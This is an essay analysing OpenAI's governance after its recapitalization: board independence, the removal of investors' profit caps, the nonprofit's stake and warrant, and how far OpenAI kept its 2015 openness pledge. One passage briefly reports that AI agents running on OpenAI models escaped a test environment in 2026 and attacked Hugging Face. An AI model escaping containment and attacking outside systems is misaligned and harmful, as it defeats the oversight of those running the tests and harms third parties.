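OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. In July it appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, their companies are significant OpenAI customers. In early September the campaign was still complaining that Kolter was the only director who served only the nonprofit.

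On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, and would attend the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. The appointment met Delaware's condition seven weeks before the deadline. It also meets California's if "current" means a director in office when the year ended, but not if it means someone who was on the board in October 2025. The second reading fits OpenAI's earlier statement on its website that a second Foundation director would "transition" off the PBC's board. California does not appear to have objected.

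The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site's assessment of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board as well. The number of directors who served only on the Foundation's board had doubled, but OpenAI had added people instead of moving an existing director, so the number who served on both boards had not fallen.

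Christiano is a more independent choice than the arithmetic suggests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it could verify from outside.

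By then a serious security incident had tested the structure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that in late June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

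The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests, but only if someone had told it about the problem. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to whatever staff it reasonably needs from the PBC, so the nonprofit's board could have got help for the committee if it lacked any.

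California has since sued the Foundation and the PBC over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on the memorandum. Still, nonprofit control was supposed to mean that the Foundation is responsible for what the company does, and the complaint treats it that way by naming it as a defendant.

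The next test will probably be a stock market listing. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company said it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that it might list in 2027.

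The filing did not itself change the nonprofit's rights, but the memorandum does not require the Foundation to keep its Class N shares through a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will keep them and that the safety committee's contractual rights will continue. Even if the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, new share sales could weaken it. If its stake fell from 26 to 20 per cent, the other shareholders could remove a director with five-sixths of their votes instead of nine-tenths.

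## Worked example: OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI described the for-profit company it created in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. Some people doubted even then that such a high cap would ever matter.

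When it announced the company, OpenAI (2019) said it wanted everyone to benefit from most of the value it created, monetary or otherwise. If it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees, whose returns it capped. It called the cap of 100 times an investment "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected lower caps in later rounds as it made progress.

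OpenAI added that it might update its "implementation as the world changes". A judge would probably read this as permission to change the caps but not to defeat their purpose, because the same passage puts the mission first even in decisions about the company's structure.

### How the caps changed

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 but was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple for new investors.

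The most detailed public account comes from documents that Kahn described in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). Once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, it would divide its profits as follows:

- Microsoft would take 75 per cent until it had recovered the $13 billion it had invested.
- Microsoft would then take 49 per cent until it had made a profit of $92 billion, about seven times its investment.
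- Other investors and employees would also take 49 per cent until they had made about $150 billion.
- After that, their shares of the profits would go to the nonprofit.

These caps add up to about $242 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) confirms Microsoft's part of the total, citing planning documents disclosed at the *Musk v. Altman* trial.

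According to the forum post, *The Information* and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reports that a footnote in the memo showed the same annual increase. Four increases would roughly double Microsoft's cap, to $191 billion.

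A cap that grows by 20 per cent a year limits investors' returns only if profits grow fast enough to reach it, and very few companies sustain such growth for decades. So the promise was already much weaker two years before OpenAI announced that it would remove the caps.

That announcement came in May 2025. Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In October 2025, the recapitalization replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares.

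### The nonprofit's stake and warrant

The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when the recapitalization closed. The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares later. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive shares under the warrant if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and more shares the further the price exceeds that level, but it did not say how many.

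The Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025 valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The 26 per cent figure dates from October 2025, and the Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since. The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026) describes an unofficial reconstruction of who owns the company, in which investors commit $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would fall to about 22 per cent, worth $190 billion. That is close to the roughly $200 billion that defence lawyers gave as its value at the trial, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

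A smaller percentage can be worth as much or more, because the new money also makes the company more valuable. The old terms had their own form of dilution, since every new investor's cap raised the amount OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit received the excess.

### When the new terms pay the nonprofit more

Let V be the total profit OpenAI ever pays out after investors have recovered their original money, and let C be the total of all the caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive roughly V − C once V exceeded C, and almost nothing before that. A 26 per cent stake gives it 0.26V. These amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V is about 1.35 times C.

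If C is $242 billion, the break-even point is $327 billion. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion in total, the nonprofit gets $52 billion under the new terms and little or nothing under the old ones. If it pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new terms and $758 billion under the old ones.

This calculation leaves out the warrant, later dilution and the timing of payments, and it simplifies the order of payment. The two shares of 49 per cent left 2 per cent, presumably for the nonprofit, which might also have received Microsoft's share before the other investors reached their cap. Both points make the old terms slightly better for the nonprofit when V is low. They do not change the break-even point, because Microsoft and the other investors would all have reached their caps by the time OpenAI had paid out about $306 billion.

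C matters far more, and the 2023 figure is out of date. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in two later rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not change its structure in time. Their caps are not public, but the table shows what C would be if these investors had Microsoft's multiple. It also shows the effect of the annual increases, assuming they applied to every investor.

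| Assumption | C (billions) | Break-even V (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Caps reported in 2023 | $242 | $327 |
| The same, plus $26.6 billion invested at Microsoft's multiple | $430 | $580 |
| 2023 caps after four increases of 20 per cent | $502 | $678 |
| 2023 caps after fifteen increases of 20 per cent | $3,729 | $5,038 |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit gave up an enormous amount in any future where OpenAI does extremely well. But if the caps rise for fifteen years, it would do about equally well under either set of terms, even if OpenAI paid out $5 trillion.

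For a pledge made to the public in 2019, the fairer baseline for compensation is the 2019 terms, including the expectation that later multiples would be lower. Investors would argue for the rising caps instead, since they had a contractual right to them, but the public had no part in that contract. If an organisation weakens its promise in a private deal and then calculates compensation from the weakened version, it never compensates the public for the first change.

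### Why a small chance of enormous profits matters

Nobody knows V, and comparing the terms at its average value is misleading. Suppose C is $1 trillion, and OpenAI has a 90 per cent chance of paying out $100 billion and a 10 per cent chance of paying out $4.1 trillion. The old terms would pay the nonprofit nothing in the first case and $3.1 trillion in the second, for an average of $310 billion. The 26 per cent stake would average $130 billion. Comparing the terms only at the average payout of $500 billion could make the old terms look worthless, because that amount is below the caps.

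OpenAI designed the cap for this kind of unlikely success. Obsolete cites a scenario, based on the work of University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Under the old terms, with C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get almost $30 trillion.

The warrant closes only part of this gap. Obsolete quotes a report in *The Information* that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at a valuation of $5 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion and C were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would need another $2.7 trillion to match the old terms.

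In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was left with 26 per cent. His description of the old terms is accurate only if OpenAI succeeds on a large scale, because the nonprofit would have received more than half the profits only once V passed twice C. Mowshowitz also thinks that control of the company was worth another 20 to 40 per cent, but this is harder to count as a loss, since the nonprofit kept much of its formal control. Even without the control premium or the word "theft", the exchange needs a justification, because the nonprofit gave up a majority of the profits in the event of great success for a moderate share at any level of success.

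### Whether the caps kept investors away

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's unusual structure, which included the caps, was getting in the way of raising money. Zingales's objection that the cap hardly constrained fundraising applies only to the first round. Microsoft's return was capped at about seven times its investment, which is about 21 per cent a year if the money arrives after ten years but only 10 per cent if it takes twenty. An investor who could buy uncapped shares in a rival might reasonably refuse those terms.

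This is also the most sympathetic reading of Altman's point about competition. Venture investors rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so even a cap that will probably never apply makes an investment less attractive. If OpenAI had been the only serious AGI project, they would have had no alternative to fund. Obsolete replies that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors would hardly fight to remove them unless they saw a real chance of that. Both arguments can be true, and Obsolete's shows how much the nonprofit was giving up.

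However, this argument concerns people who have yet to invest. Microsoft had invested its $13 billion under a cap. By 2025 the cap limited its profit to $92 billion, or about $110 billion after the first annual increase, and Microsoft could receive that only once OpenAI had earned the money. In the recapitalization it received shares worth around $135 billion, with no limit on future gains. In return, it gave up its exclusive cloud rights and lifted its restrictions on OpenAI's fundraising, according to Fortune (2025), so some of the gain compensated it for those concessions.

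Nadella testified that Microsoft held a larger stake than the nonprofit because it had taken a risk (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Microsoft did take a risk, but the cap already included a reward for it. OpenAI had set the caps according to risk from the beginning, and Microsoft had accepted a cap of about seven times its investment. A party that does better than it expected cannot claim hardship on the ground that it agreed to share the success.

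### Alternatives to removing the caps

OpenAI could have raised the caps, let them grow more slowly, or waived them only for new investors. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under each option, in billions of dollars, starting from the caps reported in 2023. For the waiver, it assumes that new investors would be entitled to a fifth of all profits. The other rows ignore new investors, who would reduce the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake to about 21 per cent if they took the same share.

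| Terms | V = 200 | V = 1,000 | V = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps as reported in 2023 | 0 | 758 | 4,758 |
| Caps doubled | 0 | 516 | 4,516 |
| Caps after ten increases of 20 per cent | 0 | 0 | 3,502 |
| Caps waived for new investors only | 0 | 558 | 3,758 |
| Caps removed for a 26 per cent stake, without the warrant | 52 | 260 | 1,300 |

Doubling the caps would still leave the nonprofit almost all of its gain from a great success. It is a good answer to investors who think the caps are too low, but not to those who want an ordinary, easily understood share.

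Rising caps would solve a different problem, which is that a fixed limit loses value the longer investors wait, much as the fixed charges on the Canal de Craponne did. Some increase is therefore reasonable, but the rate needs to be modest. At 8 per cent a year the caps would double in nine years, while at 20 per cent they would grow about fivefold in that time.

Waiving the caps for new money is the closest adaptation. It gives ordinary shares to the investors OpenAI needs to attract and leaves the earlier bargains alone. Once the remaining caps were reached, the nonprofit would still receive everything that did not belong to the new shareholders. The waiver also fits what OpenAI had promised its recent investors. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in May 2025 that OpenAI thought it could satisfy its commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank by becoming a PBC and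 exchanging profit-sharing units for ordinary stock. Those investors had a strong claim to uncapped shares, but meeting it did not require giving uncapped shares to Microsoft or the investors of 2019.

### The case for removing them

Waiving the caps only for new investors would have been difficult in practice because Microsoft could block the restructuring, and it had little reason to let new investors buy better shares than its own without getting something in return. A company with both ordinary shares and several kinds of capped interest would also have been harder to list on a stock exchange, because every buyer would have had to work out how much the capped holders could still claim. And employees with capped interests might have left for companies that offered ordinary shares.

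The nonprofit also had good reasons to want a stake. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for substantial funds. Garfinkle (2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and made large losses. Even if all that revenue had been profit, OpenAI would have needed more than 18 years at that rate to reach caps of $242 billion. Revenue has since grown to about $50 billion a year, EconoTimes reports, but the caps would have grown too.

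Taylor emphasised that the Foundation would have major resources "before AGI arrives". That is a serious argument for a charity that wants to fund work on AI's risks, because money is of little use for that work after the danger has passed or a disaster has happened. OpenAI had also warned investors that nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. For these reasons, a trustee could sensibly accept a smaller but more certain sum.

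But they justify giving the nonprofit some money early, and that did not require it to give up so much of the later money. OpenAI could have given everyone ordinary shares and made the nonprofit's warrant much larger, so that the nonprofit's stake grew once investors had received about what their old caps allowed. A warrant makes every other share less valuable, so new investors would have paid a little less for theirs, unless the extra shares came only from the holdings of those who had previously accepted caps.

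Investors accepted a warrant, so the principle was no obstacle. But that warrant starts to pay only after the share price has risen tenfold, at a valuation of at least $5 trillion. If C were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would already be worse off than under the old terms once OpenAI had paid out $1.35 trillion.

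## Worked example: OpenAI's pledge of openness

Unlike the cap on returns, OpenAI's pledge of openness never included a number, so its wording matters more. The founders made the pledge in several documents and worded it much more firmly in some than in others.

The earliest is the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. It is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry. The article on OpenAI's purpose commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing it under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Another article dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to those purposes. Under German foundation law, including the aim in the purpose article would make it harder to change. But "seek to" and "when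 applicable" leave the board a great deal of discretion.

In its public announcement three days later, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code". It also promised to share any patents it had with the world, which is a firmer commitment because researchers who are only encouraged to publish can decline.

OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016. According to a news report reposted on a blog as *THE ULTIMATE OBJECTIVE IS TO MAKE AI SELF-AWARE & AUTONOMOUS* (2024), OpenAI told the tax authorities that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission". It said it would release software under open source licences, though it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. It received the exemption that November. The exemption is the closest thing to a benefit given in exchange for the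 pledge, because taxpayers gave up revenue for an organisation that had described itself as open.

OpenAI's pledge of openness was meant to spread the benefits of AI widely. OpenAI told California in 2017 that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Simon Willison, a software developer, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns and found that OpenAI dropped similar words in 2018.

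OpenAI's original announcement may have included the word "safely" in a sentence that now lacks it. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI the day after the announcement as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". If the magazine copied it correctly, someone later removed a word that helps OpenAI, because it shows that the founders limited distribution for safety from the start. The sentence about publishing and patents seems unchanged, since it matches a copy posted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

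### The email of January 2016

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, the founders were discussing when to stop sharing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, had sent Musk an essay called "Should AI Be Open?" and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes correspondence from court cases, reproduces the exchange.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted part of the essay's argument, which concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities increase very suddenly. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from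 AI once it existed, and thought OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the email in response to an earlier lawsuit by Musk. The main text of its post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence, quoted by VentureBeat, where he wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

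The email is good evidence that Musk did not expect OpenAI to publish everything forever, but much weaker evidence of what the public expected. Sutskever's reservation was a private motive in Oertmann's sense, because the public could not see the email until 2024. Eight months after the email, OpenAI was still telling the tax authorities that sharing was central to its mission.

It also weakens any plea of hardship based on safety, because Sutskever described the danger before OpenAI had published much at all.

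### Whether the Charter had already adapted the pledge

OpenAI made part of the reservation public in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

This sentence has much of what UNIDROIT requires of a request to renegotiate. OpenAI gave notice before it withheld a major model, stated its grounds, and offered something in return. But nobody accepted the change on the public's behalf, and a party cannot normally change its own promise by announcing that it expects to keep less of it. The sentence is also a forecast, and it sets no limit on how much less OpenAI may publish.

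For people who joined or funded OpenAI after 2018, the Charter was part of what OpenAI had promised. For everyone else, it is best understood as a proposed adaptation of the original pledge, and a reasonable one where safety is concerned. It restricts only the publishing that safety affects and commits OpenAI to more publishing of another kind. OpenAI has good reason to take the Charter seriously, since its agreement with California requires it to keep publishing the Charter as its principles.

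The Charter does not cover commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI was certainly thinking about money when it wrote the document, because it anticipated needing to "marshal substantial resources". In that passage, it promises to minimise conflicts of interest but does not mention publishing. OpenAI would therefore have to justify commercial secrecy separately, just as the builder's price clause did not settle the cost of new safety regulations.

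OpenAI could reply that competition is a safety concern. The Charter warns against a race that leaves no time for precautions, and publishing methods might speed up careless rivals. This is a serious argument, but it could easily be used to justify keeping any trade secret. One test is whether OpenAI would share the same details in confidence with a government laboratory or a careful competitor. It could often do so if danger were the only reason for secrecy, but refusing because the recipient might build a better product would be a commercial decision.

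### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's first important departure from full openness was the delayed release of GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to deceive or harass others. It then released larger versions in stages while watching for misuse, and released the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

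OpenAI handled GPT-4 differently in March 2023. The model's technical report gave no details of its size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It gave no date for publishing the details it withheld.

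Michigan Public reports that at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned open sourcing after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes openness as half of the original deal and notes that OpenAI says it still honours that deal. The staged release of GPT-2 fits OpenAI's claim fairly well, but GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with it.

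Altman had doubts too. In early 2025 he was asked about releasing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. He answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added, as Willison records, that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. That May he wrote in a letter to staff that OpenAI wanted "to open source very capable models".

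In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls them its first open-weight models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists their licence as Apache 2.0, which lets people change the models and sell what they build. But Fortune pointed out that OpenAI kept the architecture, training data and methods of its most advanced models secret.

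Even gpt-oss does not meet the standard definition of open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases from various developers and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. A judge would probably not hold OpenAI to that definition, because in 2015 nobody had settled what "open source" meant for a trained model.

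OpenAI's newest models remain closed. The releases OpenAI listed between late September and early November 2026 included several versions of GPT-6 but no open-weight model.

### The safety reason

Safety concerns make a fairly narrow part of the pledge harder to keep, namely the release of weights, code or methods that would let other people do serious harm. They do not make it harder to publish safety research or share patents. A patent application describes the invention publicly anyway.

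The burden has become much heavier since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can monitor and block people who use Astra on its own servers. If it released the weights, it could not monitor or block people running their own copies, and it could not take the copies back.

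The smallest change that removes this burden is to withhold dangerous releases and keep making the others. OpenAI would need to test which releases are dangerous, and it has shown that it can. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before releasing it. They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. Even then, it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

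A test like this has limits, because OpenAI set the threshold and judged the results itself, and someone may later find a better way to train the released model for harm. Still, the test replaces a general worry with a result that outsiders can dispute. Repeating it would also show when the relief should end. A model that is too dangerous to release today may add no danger in two years, when other developers have released equally capable models or defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. OpenAI should test the model again at that point.

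The public should receive something in return for what OpenAI withholds. The return already named in the Charter is more safety, policy and standards research. This is a suitable exchange if that research increases as other publishing falls, and OpenAI could show that it does by reporting on both each year.

### The competition reason

Competition makes it harder to release models immediately. A company that publishes its best model on the first day cannot easily charge for it, and OpenAI needed to charge for its models, or at least to convince investors that it would. But commercial secrets lose value as they age, so competition is a much stronger reason to delay release than to withhold models permanently.

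Suppose a model would earn $100 million in its first year, $40 million in its second and $5 million in its third, but publishing its weights would end its sales. Publishing at once would cost the company $145 million, while publishing after two years would cost it $5 million and still give the public the whole model.

OpenAI would struggle to prove that competition was unforeseen, because it was founded to compete with Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI has a better case that it did not foresee the scale of its costs, because by its own account it realised only in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year.

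Competition does not always favour secrecy either. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the rival company Stability or someone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out at the trial. So OpenAI's chief executive thought the company would benefit from giving away the capabilities of a two-year-old model, and it is hard to see how competition could have required it to withhold them for almost three more years.

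The motive in the email is unattractive because the founders had wanted to spread control of AI, and this plan would have made it harder for newcomers to enter. That would give a judge a reason to fix the release schedule in advance, so that OpenAI could not time releases to hurt a particular rival.

A fixed date also ensures that the relief ends. Because the public eventually gets what OpenAI promised, its compensation for waiting could be modest. OpenAI would owe much more if it wanted to withhold something permanently.

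### Ranking the partial forms of openness

OpenAI could partly keep its pledge through at least five forms of openness. The table ranks them by how much of the original pledge they preserve.

| Form of openness | What the public keeps | What the public gives up | Reason for secrecy it can accommodate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of older models and methods | Almost everything, but later | Early use | Competition, and safety if each release must pass a test |
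| Access for outside researchers | Independent study of the newest models | Everyone else's freedom to study and build on them | Both |
| Publication of safety research | Research that anyone can use at once | Most other research | Both |
| Shared patents | Freedom to use patented inventions | Whatever OpenAI keeps secret | Safety |
| Free use | A useful service | The ability to inspect, change or keep the model | Both |

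Delayed release comes first because it changes only the date. It would also harm OpenAI less than it might seem. Mozilla puts the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at about four months, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest, cites a Hugging Face report that puts it at two to five months. Under a two-year rule, OpenAI would by now have released GPT-4 and everything else from before December 2024. Rivals can already download far better models. They might still learn something from methods that OpenAI continues to use, so OpenAI could reasonably hold back a method for longer if it explained why.

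Access for outside researchers is the best form of openness for models that are too dangerous or too valuable to release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements cover a secure workplace on site, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. This gives the public some independent knowledge of models it cannot examine. But the original pledge was to the world, and four organisations working under OpenAI's rules are a small part of it. A judge looking for the adaptation closest to that pledge would want more organisations, including some that OpenAI had not chosen.

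Publishing safety research reaches more people but ranks lower, because OpenAI decides what to study and which results to release. Outside researchers can ask questions the company would rather avoid. Publishing safety research is also the minimum OpenAI owes, since it promised in its Charter to share more of this research while warning that it would publish less overall.

Sharing its patents would keep one of OpenAI's clearest promises of 2015 word for word, but would do little by itself for the pledge's purpose, because a company that keeps its best methods secret may never patent them. The promise should still stay in force, since safety concerns don't make it any harder to keep. If competitors could use it to attack OpenAI, narrowing it would be enough. OpenAI could let everyone use its patents except companies that sue it for patent infringement.

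Free use comes last, although it is the form that OpenAI emphasises. Its 2024 post pointed to the free version of its AI, which hundreds of millions of people were using, and to projects that helped farmers in Kenya and India. For most people this is probably worth more than model weights they cannot run, but it is not the performance OpenAI promised. Someone who uses a free service cannot check how it works, adapt it or keep it if the company changes its mind. *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that the principles Altman published in 2026 anticipate periods when OpenAI may have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and interprets this as reserving a right to restrict access.

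Free use therefore works better as compensation to the public than as a substitute for openness. Even as compensation, it should count in full only to the extent that OpenAI would not have offered it anyway to attract paying customers.

### What Meta and xAI did with their promises

Other companies have faced the same pressures. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for several years, then kept its newer Muse models closed. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). Meta followed through on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

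The conditions resemble an adaptation for both reasons. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. The licence has "limited commercial terms", so many developers, but not all, can use the model for free. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta also withheld a stronger model, Muse Wonder, citing security and performance.

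Meta has released a model with 816 billion parameters, while the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models has 117 billion. OpenAI's licence is more generous. Neither company has released its best model, but Meta's example makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a company competing at this level cannot afford to release a large and recent one. Meta can give a model away more easily, though, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

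Musk's company xAI came closest to adopting a rule for delayed release. It released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024. In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would open each model once the next one was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August, by which time it had also launched Grok 4. The rule was a good one, but a date would have been easier to enforce than xAI's judgment of when a model was "fully out".

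Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, reports that Musk made another pledge in July 2026, when people criticised how Grok handled users' code: he would open the entire codebase of X, his social network. Publishing that code might reassure X's users, but it would not substitute for releasing an AI model's weights. If a company answers a complaint about one product by opening another, it has not adapted the promise people complained about.

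### Whether closure served the mission better

OpenAI's defenders can argue that none of these adaptations was necessary, because secrecy served the mission better than openness would have. Closed models let the company stop misuse and earn money for research and free access. Secrecy may also slow careless developers. If the pledge was meant to benefit humanity, and publishing would have done harm, insisting on publication would defeat the pledge's purpose.

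This is persuasive for a model like Astra. If anyone could download a system that breaks into well-protected networks, criminals could use it before defenders had fixed the flaws. Secrecy is still useful with a lag of four months, because defenders can use that time for repairs.

Zuckerberg replies that secrecy has its own dangers. He called it "inherently problematic" to believe that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", and wanted to distribute superintelligence widely. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in this view, and its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed suggests that Zuckerberg accepts some limits. But OpenAI's founders had much the same worry about Google in 2015, so OpenAI cannot easily dismiss it.

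One company's secrecy also limits the supply of open models less than it once did. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted by Sunil, expects developers to turn to Chinese open-weight models if Western companies offer only closed ones. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. If OpenAI withholds an old model, people who want an open one will download someone else's, possibly with weaker safeguards.

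Keeping the weights secret does not prevent every accident either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ran on OpenAI's own closed models, and outsiders had little chance of spotting the problem in advance.

The case for closure is therefore strong for the newest and most dangerous models and weak for the rest. Astra's danger can justify withholding its weights, but it does not justify keeping GPT-4's size secret more than three years after GPT-4's release, or withholding GPT-4's weights if they would pass the test OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

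## Writing the rules for adaptation into the pledge

An organisation can avoid much of the argument over hardship by including in its promise a procedure for adapting it. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, such a clause takes priority over the default renegotiation steps. A party may then request new terms only if the clause did not contemplate the event that caused the hardship. In UNIDROIT's example, a builder may do so because the contract's price index did not cover new safety regulations.

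For a public pledge, this rule would limit the promisor as well as protect it. Suppose a company reserves the right to relax a safety rule if a rival behaves recklessly. If a rival does, the company gets only the relief in its clause. If the company has a different problem, such as the cost of following the safety rule, the clause does not help, and the company has to make its case from the beginning.

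The rule is harder to apply when a clause covers the right event but works badly. In *Alcoa v. Essex*, the parties chose the wholesale price index to track Alcoa's non-labour costs, but the index stopped tracking them when electricity prices soared. Essex could have argued that the clause already covered rising costs and so ruled out any further request. Alcoa could have replied that it covered only ordinary increases, not an oil shock. Parties can prevent this dispute by deciding in advance what happens if their formula fails.

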